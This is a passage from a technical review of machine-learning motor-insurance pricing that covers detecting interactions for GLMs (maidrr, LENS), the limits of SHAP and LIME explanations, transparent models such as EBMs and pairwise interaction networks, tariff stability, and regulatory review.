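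Havrylenko and Heger observed similar behaviour before this explanation appeared. They simulated claims for 2 million policies with ten inputs and two true interactions, fitted boosted trees, and calculated Friedman's statistic on samples of the policies. On a sample of 10,000, the two true pairs ranked highest, at 0.85 and 0.22. On a sample of 100,000, with the same trees, some false pairs reached 1, including a pair of inputs that did not affect claims.

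### From the black box to a better GLM

The seven-factor French models from the first section show how an actuary can use these tools to improve a GLM. The work has four steps:

1. Compare the accuracy of the GLM and the black box. If the gap is small, the GLM may be good enough already.
2. Compare the importance rankings, to find factors that the GLM may represent badly.
3. Compare the PD plots of the important factors, and replace straight lines with curves where the black box has curves.
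4. Rank the pairs in the black box by interaction strength and add the strongest.

The gap in accuracy was large, and the PD plots showed that straight lines did not fit the effects of vehicle age or driver age. The improved GLM therefore uses a five-parameter natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, for each variable.

H² exceeded 0.2 for three pairs of features. The unnormalised version ranked vehicle age and brand first, and only this interaction was added to the GLM, to keep the model readable. In separate PD plots of vehicle age for each brand, the curve for brand B12 looked very different from the others, which showed where the interaction lay. The improved GLM has a separate vehicle age curve for each brand. It explains 3.3% of the deviance, more than the generalized additive model, which has flexible curves but no interactions.

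A second version relied on SHAP dependence plots and did better still. It has an indicator for new cars, a term for new B12 cars in place of a separate curve for every brand, and an interaction between fuel and cars up to five years old. An interaction detector only identifies which two variables interact, so an actuary who relies on it alone may use many coefficients for an effect that needs one.

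Gao and Sun's analysis of the full nine-factor data confirms that this interaction is concentrated in new B12 cars, which make up 64% of the new cars in the portfolio. They have 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands. In one fitted model, new B12 cars accounted for 64% of the pair's interaction variance, and their predicted rate was 2.3 times what the two main effects alone would give.

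### Two procedures that automate the search

Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, turned the workflow into a procedure called maidrr, which takes any black box and returns a GLM in which every factor has a limited number of levels. It begins with the PD curve of each factor and groups values with similar predictions. For a factor with m values, it chooses the number of groups k that minimises

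$$\sum_{q=1}^{m} w_q\,(z_q-\tilde z_q)^2+\lambda\log_{10}k$$

where z is the height of the PD curve at a value, z̃ is the average height in that value's group, and w is the share of policies with that value. A larger λ produces fewer groups, and a factor left with one group drops out of the tariff.

For interactions, the procedure first discards the weaker pairs of variables, using a cut-off on Friedman's H-statistic. For each remaining pair, it subtracts the two variables' partial dependence curves from their joint partial dependence surface. It then groups combinations of values with similar remainders, whether or not they are neighbours. Cross-validation on the claims sets the tuning parameter λ, separately for main effects and interactions. The final GLM is also fitted to the claims, so the black box determines only the groups.

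In a Norwegian portfolio, the interaction between the annual distance limit and the region needs only one coefficient, which lowers the predicted frequency by 8% for policies that combine the riskiest level of one factor with a low-risk level of the other.

Henckaerts and colleagues tested the procedure on six motor portfolios. On average, the GLM's Poisson deviance was 0.64% higher than that of the boosted trees, compared with 1.97% higher for a depth-four decision tree fitted to the boosted predictions and 4.79% higher for a linear surrogate. On the French data, the GLM's deviance was 0.92% higher than that of the boosted trees.

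Factors such as a car's weight, value and horsepower are strongly correlated, so they also checked whether ALE would have led to different groups. For five vehicle characteristics in one portfolio, the PD and ALE curves were very similar wherever there were many policies. This supports using PD curves to group single factors, but they did not compare PD with ALE for pairs of factors.

In *Black-box guided generalised linear model building with non-life pricing applications*, Lindholm and Palmquist (2024) changed the goal from copying the black box to predicting claims. They also start from PD functions, but use a regression tree fitted to the observed claims to decide which groups to keep. Two groups merge if separating them does not improve predictions on held-back data. For interactions, they take the five pairs with the highest values of Friedman's statistic. A lasso penalty then removes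 coefficients that contribute little to the final GLM.

The table gives the percentage by which each GLM's deviance exceeds that of the boosted trees. Lindholm and Palmquist held back a third of each portfolio for this comparison and also ran maidrr themselves.

| Portfolio | maidrr, reported by Henckaerts and colleagues | maidrr, rerun by Lindholm and Palmquist | Lindholm and Palmquist's GLM | Coefficients in their GLM |
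|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.92% | 1.22% | 0.58% | 127 |
| Belgian | 0.49% | 0.09% | −0.29% | 146 |
| Australian | 0.10% | 2.53% | −0.04% | 16 |
| Norwegian | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 15 |

These percentages look small because most of the deviance is due to chance. If the boosted trees explained 7% of the French deviance, a GLM with a deviance 0.58% higher than theirs would explain about 6.5%, and one with a deviance 1.22% higher would explain about 5.9%. Both GLMs would keep most of the trees' improvement over a constant price.

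The table does not establish which procedure is better. The two runs of maidrr differ more on the Australian data than the two procedures do on the French data, and Lindholm and Palmquist acknowledge that they may not have tuned maidrr well. On the Australian and Norwegian data, a standard GLM without interactions slightly beat the boosted trees, so there was little interaction for either procedure to find.

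Both procedures calculate PD functions for the claim rate, although their GLMs are multiplicative. Lindholm and Palmquist point out that such functions do not isolate interactions in the usual sense, and that they use the functions only to form groups. But a ranking on this scale can also favour pairs of factors whose effects merely multiply. Both procedures also select pairs with a statistic that can miss a strong interaction between factors with strong effects. Cross-validation and the lasso can later remove a useless pair, but they cannot restore one that the ranking left out.

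### Different searches, different pairs

Published searches of freMTPL2 disagree about which pairs matter. Schelldorfer and Wüthrich, whose 2019 results Havrylenko and Heger use as their main point of comparison, identified five:

- vehicle power and vehicle age
- vehicle power and brand
- vehicle age and brand
- vehicle age and fuel
- driver age and bonus-malus level

Havrylenko and Heger started from the same kind of GLM and trained boosted trees to correct its predictions. Friedman's statistic was clearly above zero for five pairs of variables: vehicle age and fuel (0.34), driver age and region (0.27), driver age and bonus-malus level (0.17), bonus-malus level and brand (0.10), and vehicle age and bonus-malus level (0.07). Only two of these pairs are on Schelldorfer and Wüthrich's list.

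Vehicle age and brand, the strongest pair in the seven-factor model, scored zero. The most likely reason is that the best boosted model had only 100 trees, and perhaps none of them split on both factors. With so few trees, a zero is weak evidence that the two factors don't interact in the portfolio.

Their main method uses a neural network instead. The GLM's log rate goes straight to the output, and the network adds a correction that starts at zero, so training begins with the GLM's accuracy and anything the network learns is something the GLM lacks. To rank the pairs, they read the network's weights. A neuron in the first layer can combine two inputs only if both have sizeable weights, so the score for inputs a and b is

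$$s(a,b)=\sum_{j}\zeta_j\,\min\left(|W_{j,a}|,\,|W_{j,b}|\right)$$

where W holds the first-layer weights and ζ measures how strongly neuron j can influence the output. In the simulation, this took 1.2 seconds once the network was trained, and it ranked the two true interactions first and second.

On the French data, the network ranked the pair of vehicle age and bonus-malus level first. Schelldorfer and Wüthrich's five pairs ranked 2nd, 7th, 9th, 22nd and 26th. The weights do not measure an effect on the price, which may explain part of the difference. In Gao and Sun's tests on neural networks, the top 15 pairs by this kind of score included 67% of the true pairs, compared with 95% for the unnormalised interaction.

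To choose among the top ten pairs, Havrylenko and Heger kept the GLM fixed and fitted a small extra GLM for each pair. The AIC, which adds a penalty of 2 for each coefficient, was lowest for bonus-malus level and region. The BIC, whose penalty per coefficient is the logarithm of the number of policies (about 13 here), was lowest for vehicle age and fuel, a pair that needs far fewer coefficients. Deviance on held-back policies gave no reason to prefer any pair, since it was the same to four decimal places for all ten.

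### Asking a second model

A high score may come from a pattern that the black box found in one sample by chance. Gao and Sun therefore train a second model on different policies and check whether it learns the same interaction. Their method, LENS, works as follows:

1. Split the policies into a discovery part, a confirmation part and an evaluation part, and train the same kind of model on each of the first two.
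2. For every pair, compute the discovery model's joint PD surface F on a grid of values a and b. Subtract the row mean and the column mean from every cell and add back the overall mean. What remains is the residual table r, which contains only the interaction.
3. Rank the pairs by the strength of r, the square root of its weighted average square.
4. Compute the same table for the confirmation model, with the evaluation policies supplying the other factors, and compare the two tables cell by cell.

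The comparison gives the replication ratio

$$\theta=\frac{\langle r_D,\,r_C\rangle}{\lVert r_D\rVert^2}$$

where D and C stand for discovery and confirmation, and the brackets denote the weighted average of the products of matching cells. A ratio of 1 means that the second model contains the whole pattern, 0 that it contains none of it.

For the toy tariff, the residual table has four cells:

| | Low level | High level |
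|---|---|---|
| Older driver | +0.025 | −0.076 |
| Young driver | −0.076 | +0.228 |

The interaction's strength is 0.076. If a second model learned an extra factor of 1.35 instead of 1.5 for young drivers with a high level, every cell would shrink by the same proportion and θ would be log 1.35/log 1.5, or 0.74. If it gave these drivers a 10% discount instead, θ would be −0.26.

### The floor on strength

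A ratio ignores size, so two models can replicate a pattern perfectly even when it is negligible. They may also share an interaction that the true log rate doesn't have. Suppose the true log rate is ax₁ + bx₂, with both inputs equal to −1 or 1, and a tree with three leaves splits on x₂ only where x₁ = 1. The tree then contains the interaction ½bx₁x₂, and will contain it again when refitted to new data.

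Gao and Sun therefore require the reproduced strength, θ times the strength in the discovery model, to exceed a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. They test this requirement on the evaluation policies, with a correction for testing many pairs at once that aims to keep the expected share of listed pairs that fail it below 5%.

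The third amount matters most when the data contain no interactions. In simulated data of this kind with 50 inputs, an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs passed when neural networks were used without this floor, and none passed with it. An actuary can replace the 2% with a tolerance that suits the tariff, such as 0.01 on the log scale, or about 1% of the claim rate.

On simulated data with three true interactions among 1,225 pairs, LENS with XGBoost returned exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs, and the three plus one extra pair in the other run. On ten benchmark functions, it found 91% of the interactions that moved predictions by at least 2% of their spread, and no false ones. DIAMOND, a competing method, found 45%. The 2% cut-off favours LENS because it equals LENS's floor, but LENS still led when Gao and Sun lowered the cut-off to 1%.

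### Twelve of 36 French pairs

Gao and Sun ran LENS on five random splits of freMTPL2, with about 184,000 policies for each model. LENS kept 12 of the 36 pairs on average. The table lists the 11 pairs it kept in at least four splits, followed by two disputed ones.

| Pair | Earlier report | Splits in which kept | Average replication ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age, brand | Schelldorfer and Wüthrich | 5 | 0.90 |
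| Driver age, bonus-malus level | both | 5 | 0.62 |
| Driver age, region | Havrylenko and Heger | 5 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle age, fuel | both | 5 | 0.96 |
| Vehicle power, vehicle age | Schelldorfer and Wüthrich | 5 | 0.98 |
| Vehicle power, driver age | neither | 5 | 0.80 |
| Brand, fuel | neither | 5 | 0.99 |
| Vehicle age, bonus-malus level | Havrylenko and Heger | 4 | 0.65 |
| Bonus-malus level, brand | Havrylenko and Heger | 4 | 0.65 |
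| Driver age, brand | neither | 4 | 0.63 |
| Vehicle power, brand | Schelldorfer and Wüthrich | 4 | 0.63 |
| Bonus-malus level, region | Havrylenko and Heger's AIC choice | 1 | 0.20 |
| Vehicle age, region | high in Havrylenko and Heger's network | 0 | 0.10 |

The 11 pairs include all eight from the two earlier lists, so those lists seem incomplete rather than contradictory. But all three studies used the same portfolio, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

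The pair of vehicle age and region shows why a ranking is not enough. It was the fourth strongest pair on average, so a rule that keeps the top five, like Lindholm and Palmquist's, would usually have added it to the tariff. Yet the second model never reproduced more than 21% of the pattern. In the first split, 62% of the pair's interaction variance came from new cars, for which the first model had a separate correction in each region. The second model's corrections were similar in size but mostly different in direction. Each part of the data had only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region, and each model had fitted the random variation among them.

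The interaction between driver age and bonus-malus level, by contrast, has a pattern that makes sense in a tariff. In both models, a bonus-malus level of 95 raised the rate more than the main effects implied for drivers under 36, and less for drivers over 43.

To see what the pairs were worth, Gao and Sun added them to an additive model of boosted trees and measured the deviance on held-back policies:

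| Model | Pairs | Poisson deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.3128 |
| With the strongest pairs by rank alone | 7 | 0.3108 |
| With the strongest pairs by rank alone | 12 | 0.3102 |
| With the pairs that LENS kept | 12 | 0.3095 |
| With all pairs | 36 | 0.3091 |
| Black box | | 0.3055 |

The 12 replicated pairs achieve 90% of the reduction from all 36. The fairest comparison is with the 12 highest-ranked pairs, which achieve about 71%, so testing for replication selects better pairs as well as shortening the list. Even all 36 pairs close only about half of the gap to the black box. Some of the remaining gap may be due to interactions among three or more factors, and some may be due to the simple way the pairs entered the model, each with a fixed shape from the discovery part and a single coefficient.

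The test helps most when data are scarce. With 20,000 policies per model, the black box did worse than the additive model (a deviance of 0.3173 against 0.3159). Adding the six or seven pairs that replicated lowered the additive model's deviance to 0.3132, while adding all 36 pairs gave 0.3143. A small insurer could therefore learn useful interactions from a black box that it would not want to use for pricing.

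### Where replication fails

Splitting the data leaves only a third of the policies to train each model, so the test may fail to confirm weak interactions. freMTPL2 also contains the duplicate rows described in the first section, and if copies of one policy fall into both training parts, the two models are less independent than the test requires. LENS also relies on averaged surfaces, so it misses an interaction that has opposite signs in two halves of the portfolio.

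Correlated factors cause the most serious problem. Gao and Sun simulated an outcome with one interaction, between x₀ and x₁, and added a noisy copy of each input with a correlation of 0.9. In 19 of 20 runs with XGBoost, LENS returned the true pair and two false ones, each with a copy in place of x₀ or x₁. The trees had used the copies to represent part of the interaction, at about a seventh of its true strength, and they did so again on new data. The false pairs do interact in the fitted trees, so no test of the model's stability can reject them.

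Raising the floor to 10% of the spread of the predictions removed nearly all the false pairs in this simulation, but on the benchmark functions it also lost 84% of the interactions worth finding. Switching to neural networks helped more, with LENS returning only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. Gao and Sun suggest that using different kinds of model for discovery and confirmation might remove such proxies, but they have not tried it.

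In a motor tariff, population density and area code carry nearly the same information, so another variable's interaction with one of them can also appear on the list as an interaction with the other. An actuary can add the two interaction terms to the GLM separately and then together. If the second term no longer lowers the deviance on held-back policies once the first is in the model, the tariff needs only one of them.

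## Whether an explanation of the model describes the risk

When two rating factors carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, and the claims data may not show which one it should use. Suppose a SHAP explanation gives a young driver a factor of 1.30 for youth. This supports the conclusion that this tariff charges extra for youth, but not that next year's tariff will do the same or that being young causes accidents, because ALE plots, LIME and SHAP are all calculated from one fitted model. Whether next year's tariff will look the same depends on how firmly the data determine the model, and the causes of accidents may include things the insurer never recorded.

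### Two tariffs that agree on 90 policies in 100

In the toy portfolio, the B-only tariff doubles the rate for a high bonus-malus level and ignores age. Another tariff could split the same loading equally on the log scale, so that youth and a high level each multiply the rate by √2 (about 1.41). The table gives both tariffs' predictions in claims per 100 years.

| Policies | Number | B-only tariff | Split tariff |
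|---|---|---|---|
| Older, low level | 70 | 8 | 8 |
| Older, high level | 5 | 16 | 11.3 |
| Young, low level | 5 | 8 | 11.3 |
| Young, high level | 20 | 16 | 16 |

A young driver with a high level pays the same under both tariffs, but interventional SHAP gives this driver's youth a value of 0 under the B-only tariff and 0.26 under the split tariff, which correspond to factors of 1.00 and 1.30. Both explanations are correct because each describes its own tariff.

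Only the ten policies on which the tariffs disagree can show which is closer to the truth. If the B-only tariff is exactly right, the split tariff's expected deviance is 0.3% higher. In a test on 1,000 policies, each in force for a full year, the split tariff would have the lower deviance nearly a quarter of the time. With 10,000 policies, this would happen about 3% of the time. More data help, but the closer the correlation, the more data are needed to distinguish the tariffs. If all young drivers and no older drivers had a high level, no amount of data would distinguish them.

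Many models can predict about equally well while using the inputs quite differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. An insurer sees this effect at the annual update. If last year's model resembled the B-only tariff and this year's resembles the split tariff, the young driver with a high level pays the same premium as before, but the explanation now includes a 30% loading for youth.

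### How well explanations recover the truth

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42.5% treated an explanation of the model as evidence about the real outcome, for example about what makes customers leave. The share was 16.1% in the leading journals.

To see how risky this is, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases from formulas they knew. They varied the number of inputs, curved terms and interactions, and the correlation between one pair of inputs. For each dataset they chose the most accurate of several kinds of model, explained it, and scored the explanation in two ways:

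- **Direction:** when one input of a case changes and the others stay fixed, how often do the explanation and the true outcome move the same way?
- **Strength:** how closely does the importance ranking from the model match the ranking from the true formula, measured by rank correlation?

Average scores were high, and SHAP did better than LIME, but scores on some datasets were much lower. SHAP's lowest strength scores were about 0.5, and so were LIME's lowest direction scores, which is no better than chance.

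Wang and colleagues found the Rashomon effect, in which models of similar accuracy have different explanations. For each dataset, they took ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of one another and ranked each model's inputs by mean absolute SHAP. An input's rank typically varied by about a tenth of the number of inputs, or two places if there were 20 inputs. In one dataset, though, the same input ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

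An accurate model was necessary for a good explanation but did not guarantee one. An increase of five percentage points in accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. Of the data's properties, correlation between inputs reduced the quality of explanations the most. This result partly reflects the test's design, because in a third of the datasets one input was an exact copy of another, and no method could divide the effect between them correctly. In other respects the test was easier than a motor tariff. Only one pair of inputs was correlated and the outcomes contained little noise, whereas in a motor tariff several rating factors depend on one another and claims depend mostly on chance.

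When equally accurate models agreed on the importance ranking, the ranking was usually close to the truth, so disagreement is a useful warning sign. Across datasets, the correlation between this agreement and the strength score was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. For agreement on the predictions, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.02. Agreement on the ranking was a much weaker guide to direction, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.22.

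Attempts to improve the explanations helped less. Increasing the SHAP background from 500 to 2,000 cases made no significant difference. It is unclear whether averaging the explanations of ten good models helps, because the article's main text reports better direction scores for SHAP, while its appendix reports significantly lower ones.

A pricing team can check agreement with little effort by fitting boosted trees with several seeds and settings, adding a neural network, keeping the models with nearly the same deviance on held-back policies, and comparing their explanations. If the factor for youth ranges from 1.00 to 1.30, the team should report the range. Agreement does not prove that the explanations describe the risk, because models that penalise large coefficients tend to share an effect between correlated factors. They might all resemble the split tariff even if claims depended only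 on the bonus-malus level.

### A cause the insurer does not record

Even models that agree perfectly can mislead anyone looking for causes. Suppose that driving more than 20,000 km a year raises the claim rate from 8 to 16 per 100 years, fuel has no effect, and the insurer does not record mileage. If 60% of diesel drivers and 20% of petrol drivers exceed that distance, diesel cars average 12.8 claims per 100 years and petrol cars 9.6. Any good model will therefore give diesel a relativity of 1.33.

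A PD plot, an ALE plot and SHAP will all show this relativity between diesel and petrol cars correctly, and every refit on new data will reproduce it. But a driver who switches from a diesel car to a petrol one and drives as far as before pays 25% less and has just as many accidents. The reason is mileage, which no query of the model can reveal because it is not among the model's inputs.

This does not harm pricing as long as the relation between fuel and mileage stays the same. The 1.33 is then a fair average, and an insurer that ignored fuel would predict claims less well. But the tariff can become inaccurate when the portfolio changes. If a marketing campaign attracts city drivers and the share of diesel drivers with a high mileage falls to 30%, the true rate for diesel drivers is 10.4, and the tariff overcharges them by 23% on average.

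freMTPL2 does not record mileage either. The GLM in the first section charges petrol cars 7% more than diesel cars. If diesel owners in that portfolio drive further, petrol's own effect is probably larger than 7%, but the data cannot show by how much.

The bonus-malus level is an even clearer case of a predictor that is not a cause, because it is a record of past claims. If an insurer reset every driver's level to 50, predicted rates would fall sharply, but actual claims would change only if people then drove differently.

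Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing the hypotheses with methods designed for the purpose, such as regression, causal inference or experiments. In the diesel example, the insurer could collect odometer readings for a sample of policies and refit the model with mileage included. If the relativity for diesel then fell to about 1, mileage would be the better rating factor.

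### Fitting a transparent model instead

Some researchers conclude that insurers should use models that people can read directly rather than explain black boxes. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, object that post-hoc tools only approximate a model's logic, and that someone can build a model that hides its real behaviour from these tools.

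The main candidates all have the same form on the log scale:

$$\log\mu(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

If a model contains only main effects and pairwise interactions, an actuary can draw each main effect as a curve and each interaction as a heat map. Adding the values for one policy gives its log rate exactly. Côté and Côté (2026) call such models functionally transparent in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*. GLMs are one example, and newer ones differ in how they learn the curves.

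**Explainable boosting machines (EBMs)** divide each factor into bins, then cycle through the factors. At each step, the algorithm fits a shallow tree to one factor alone and adds a small part of the result to that factor's curve. After many rounds, it selects the most promising pairs of factors and fits a surface for each pair in the same way.

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2026) compares EBMs with GLMs, XGBoost, neural networks and other models. Côté and Côté summarise the EBMs' accuracy in that study as comparable to XGBoost's or slightly better. Krúpová and colleagues add that fitting the factors in turn limits the effects of collinearity. However, it does not show which of two correlated factors matters. In the toy portfolio, the early rounds would give age part of the loading even if claims depended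 only on the bonus-malus level.

The Actuarial Neural Additive Model fits a separate small neural network to each factor and each selected pair of factors. It can also force a curve to be smooth or rise steadily, which Laub and colleagues required for the bonus-malus level. On Belgian motor claim frequencies, it kept seven of 11 factors and five pairs. Its average negative log-likelihood on test policies was 0.3788, against 0.3795 for an ordinary neural network, 0.3798 for boosted trees, 0.3801 for an EBM and 0.3803 for a GLM. Differences in deviance are twice as large, so its deviance is about 0.002 lower than that of boosted trees, or 0.4% of the usual deviance on these data.

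The winning margin is small and comes from a single test set, and at least one of the competing models may have been poorly tuned. The GAM scored 0.3840, clearly worse than the GLM, although it should be able to match a GLM by using straight lines.

*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) describes a model, the PIN, that includes every pair of factors. The model turns each factor into a list of ten numbers and passes every pair of lists through one shared network, together with a learned label that identifies the pair. The network's output lies between 0 and 1, like a softened yes-or-no split in a tree. The log rate is a weighted sum of 45 such outputs, nine for single factors and 36 for pairs.

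The table shows the results on the cleaned version of freMTPL2.

| Model | Test deviance (hundredths) | Deviance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 25.445 | – |
| GLM with 50 parameters | 24.102 | 5.3% |
| GAM | 23.956 | 5.9% |
| Ten ordinary neural networks, averaged | 23.783 | 6.5% |
| Ten Credibility Transformers, averaged | 23.711 | 6.8% |
| One PIN (average of ten runs) | 23.740 | 6.7% |
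| Ten PINs, averaged | 23.667 | 7.0% |

The Credibility Transformer is a more complex neural network without this transparent form. The comparison includes no boosted trees, so it does not show whether PINs beat the most common black box. The average of ten PINs' rates is also not an exact sum of pairwise terms on the log scale, so 6.7% is the fairest figure for a fully transparent model.

Gao and Sun's additive model closed only about half of the gap to the black box. The fixed shapes of its pairwise terms seem to explain this shortfall more than the missing three-way interactions do, because a model limited to pairwise interactions can predict about as well as networks without that limit.

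SHAP also takes much less computation when a model has only pairwise interactions. As factors are added in a given order, each interaction goes entirely to whichever of its two factors comes later. Averaging over one order and its reverse therefore gives each factor half of the interaction, as the Shapley formula requires. For nine factors, this takes 20 values of v instead of 512. Richman and colleagues explained 100 predictions in 23 seconds on a laptop, using 2,000 background policies.

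### What transparency leaves open

A transparent model can be described in more than one way. The toy tariff doubles the rate for a high bonus-malus level and multiplies it by a further 1.5 if the driver is also young. One table could list no general loading for youth and a 50% surcharge for young drivers with a high level. Another could list a general loading of 50% for youth and a discount of a third for young drivers with a low level. Both tables give the same prices. Krúpová and colleagues warn that main effects can change for this reason when a modeller adds interactions. The insurer needs a convention, such as requiring each interaction to average zero over either factor.

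Even when a model is transparent, its curves don't necessarily show what causes accidents. In the PIN's SHAP values for the French data, age mostly lowers the prediction for drivers under 40 and raises it for those between 40 and 60. Taken as a fact about road safety, this would mean that young drivers are safer, but the youngest have far more claims. Their bonus-malus level already includes much of the surcharge for new drivers, so the effect of age compares drivers at similar levels. An older driver at level 100 has probably caused accidents, while a young one may just be new.

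### Whether transparent tariffs keep their shape

Côté and Côté tested what happens to these curves when an insurer retrains its model. They fitted each model to training policies from 70% of a portfolio, then added training policies from the other 30% and refitted from scratch. They measured the change in structure by comparing every curve and surface before and after:

$$\text{RMSS}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t\left[f_t^{\text{after}}(x_i)-f_t^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right]^2}$$

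Here t runs over all main effects and interactions, and i over the test policies. They also calculated the average absolute percentage change in the predictions.

The two measures can differ widely. If a refit replaced the B-only tariff with the split tariff, the RMSS would be 0.21, because half of the loading moves from one factor to the other. The average price would change by only 3.5%, because 90 in 100 policies would keep the same price.

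The table gives the results for claim frequency on three public motor portfolios. The GLMs have straight-line effects for numeric factors and no interactions.

| Portfolio | Model | Poisson deviance | Average price change | RMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | GLM | 0.2696 | 2.3% | 0.042 |
| | EBM | 0.2775 | 2.4% | 0.032 |
| | XGBoost | 0.2698 | 2.7% | – |
| Belgian | GLM | 0.5371 | 1.7% | 0.021 |
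| | GAM | 0.5368 | 3.2% | 0.159 |
| | EBM | 0.5346 | 6.1% | 0.108 |
| | XGBoost | 0.5327 | 7.5% | – |
| pg15training | GLM | 0.5032 | 4.1% | 0.063 |
| | GAM | 0.4915 | 5.3% | 4.165 |
| | EBM | 0.4864 | 10.6% | 0.143 |
| | XGBoost | 0.4911 | 8.5% | – |

XGBoost has no RMSS because its trees can combine more than two factors. The GLM's prices changed least on every portfolio. The EBM was more accurate than the GLM on two of the three portfolios, but its prices changed more than twice as much as the GLM's on those two. On pg15training, the EBM's prices changed even more than XGBoost's. A tariff that people can read may therefore still change from one year to the next.

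The Belgian curves moved mainly where there were few policies. Nearly all of the GAM's instability came from the effect of vehicle age for the oldest cars. The EBM's instability was spread over vehicle age, the policyholder's age, latitude, longitude and several interactions. Most of the unstable interactions were in only one of the two versions, because the algorithm selected different pairs of variables after the update.

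Two simple measures reduced the price changes caused by retraining. The first is to start the new model from the old model's predictions, so that it learns only corrections. For Belgian frequencies, this reduced the EBM's RMSS by 52% and its average price change from 6.1% to 2.4%, while its deviance rose by 0.1%. XGBoost's average price change fell from 7.5% to 2.1%, with no loss of accuracy. The second is to keep the old tuning settings, which reduced XGBoost's average price change to 4.0% and the EBM's to 5.2%.

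A stable tariff can be wrong. A constant price, for example, never changes shape, and a model that starts from last year's predictions may also keep last year's mistakes. If the first model resembled the split tariff, anchoring later models to it would help preserve its loading for young drivers. The datasets have no dates, so Côté and Côté divided them at random. Their results therefore show how much tariffs change because of sampling and tuning, but not how they respond when driving habits or repair costs change.

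An insurer can make a similar comparison for a black box by calculating SHAP values for the same policies before and after retraining, using the same background portfolio. With interventional SHAP values, the formula gives the exact RMSS of the centred curves if the model has no interactions, and an approximation for boosted trees.

### When to choose which

The case for a transparent tariff is strong when it is almost as accurate as an opaque one, and these studies suggest that it often is. A transparent model had the lowest deviance on two of the three portfolios: the plain GLM on the Norwegian data and the EBM on pg15training. On the Belgian data, the EBM's deviance was 0.4% higher than XGBoost's. With a transparent model, the insurer can see exactly what it charges for, can correct an implausible curve by hand and doesn't have to ask whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

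A black box is useful as a benchmark even if nobody prices with it. On the Belgian data, the EBM closed only a little over half of the gap between the GLM and XGBoost, which an insurer would not have known without fitting XGBoost. Post-hoc tools can then show what the transparent tariff lacks, as they did for the French GLM.

Large transparent models may also need explanation tools such as SHAP. A pairwise interaction network (PIN) for nine factors has 36 interaction surfaces, too many for an underwriter to consult for one premium, and Richman and colleagues use SHAP to explain theirs. Unlike with a black box, anyone who doubts the SHAP summary can check it against the curves and surfaces that produced the price.

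## Explaining a premium to supervisors and policyholders

Supervisors and policyholders ask different questions about a tariff than the insurer's actuaries do. Supervisors want to know whether the tariff is justified and lawful, while policyholders want to know why their premium is high, why it went up and what would lower it.

| Question | Who asks | What helps | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
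| Does the price move with each factor as expected? | Supervisor | PD and ALE plots | Whether claims move the same way |
| Do claims justify the factor? | Supervisor | Actual and predicted claims on held-back policies, level by level | Whether the factor causes claims |
| Does the tariff disadvantage a protected group? | Supervisor | A claims model that includes the protected characteristic | What the law counts as unfair |
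| Why is my premium high? | Policyholder | SHAP values in euros, with the comparison stated | What a change would save |
| Why did it go up? | Policyholder | Last year's premium, updated one change at a time | Whether the new price is fair |
| What would lower it? | Policyholder | Rerunning the tariff with other details | Whether claims would fall too |

LIME could also explain why a premium is high, but the contributions in its explanation may not add up to the premium. Delcaillau and colleagues point out that importance rankings and PD plots are mainly useful to actuaries, because they do not explain the exact price one person pays.

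### Rate filings in the United States

US insurers present their rates to state regulators and answer questions about how they calculated them. In many states, a filing with a large rate change or a new kind of model may get closer scrutiny. In 2017, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) surveyed its members, the state regulators, about predictive models. The regulators often named complex filings and their own lack of resources or expertise as key difficulties. Thirty-three said help with reviewing GLMs would be useful, and 34 said the same about more advanced models.

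NAIC guidance from 2019, written mainly for GLMs, asks reviewers to check several things, including:

- how much the model changes individual premiums, and how the insurer will explain this to customers who ask
- whether each input has an intuitive or demonstrable relationship to expected claims or expenses
- whether the relativities discriminate unfairly

ALE plots, LIME and SHAP help with only part of this. A reviewer has to compare old and new prices policy by policy to see how much premiums change. A PD plot can show that the tariff charges more for a high bonus-malus level, but only claims data can show that drivers at that level cost more. And a SHAP value of zero for a protected characteristic does not rule out that the model uses a proxy for it, as the district example showed.

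In February 2026, Raymond Sheh of Johns Hopkins University gave a talk on SHAP, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, to the book club of an NAIC task force, speaking in a personal capacity. He distinguished explanations that justify one decision from explanations that teach, which let the reader predict other decisions. A GLM's table of relativities teaches, because a reviewer can use it to work out the price of any policy. Sheh classed SHAP as a justification, because its values apply to a single case and a slight change to that case can invalidate them.

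A reviewer cannot tell from a SHAP chart how far its values generalise, because age gets the same kind of bar whether the model is a GLM or boosted trees. Sheh asks whether reviewers who judged such a chart believing it came from a GLM would change their minds if they learned it came from another kind of model. They should, because they can apply the bar to other drivers of the same age only if the model is a GLM.

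Sheh also warns that an outsider usually cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how a model works or is merely consistent with its outputs. Researchers have shown that a modeller can make such plots and attributions look harmless, so a supervisor cannot rely on them alone. A stronger check is to run the tariff on policies the supervisor chooses and compare the prices with claims. If the tariff is transparent, the supervisor can also read its curves.

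### European law

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems for risk assessment and pricing as high-risk only in life and health insurance, as *From Explaining to Enabling* notes. Motor and home tariffs therefore fall outside this category.

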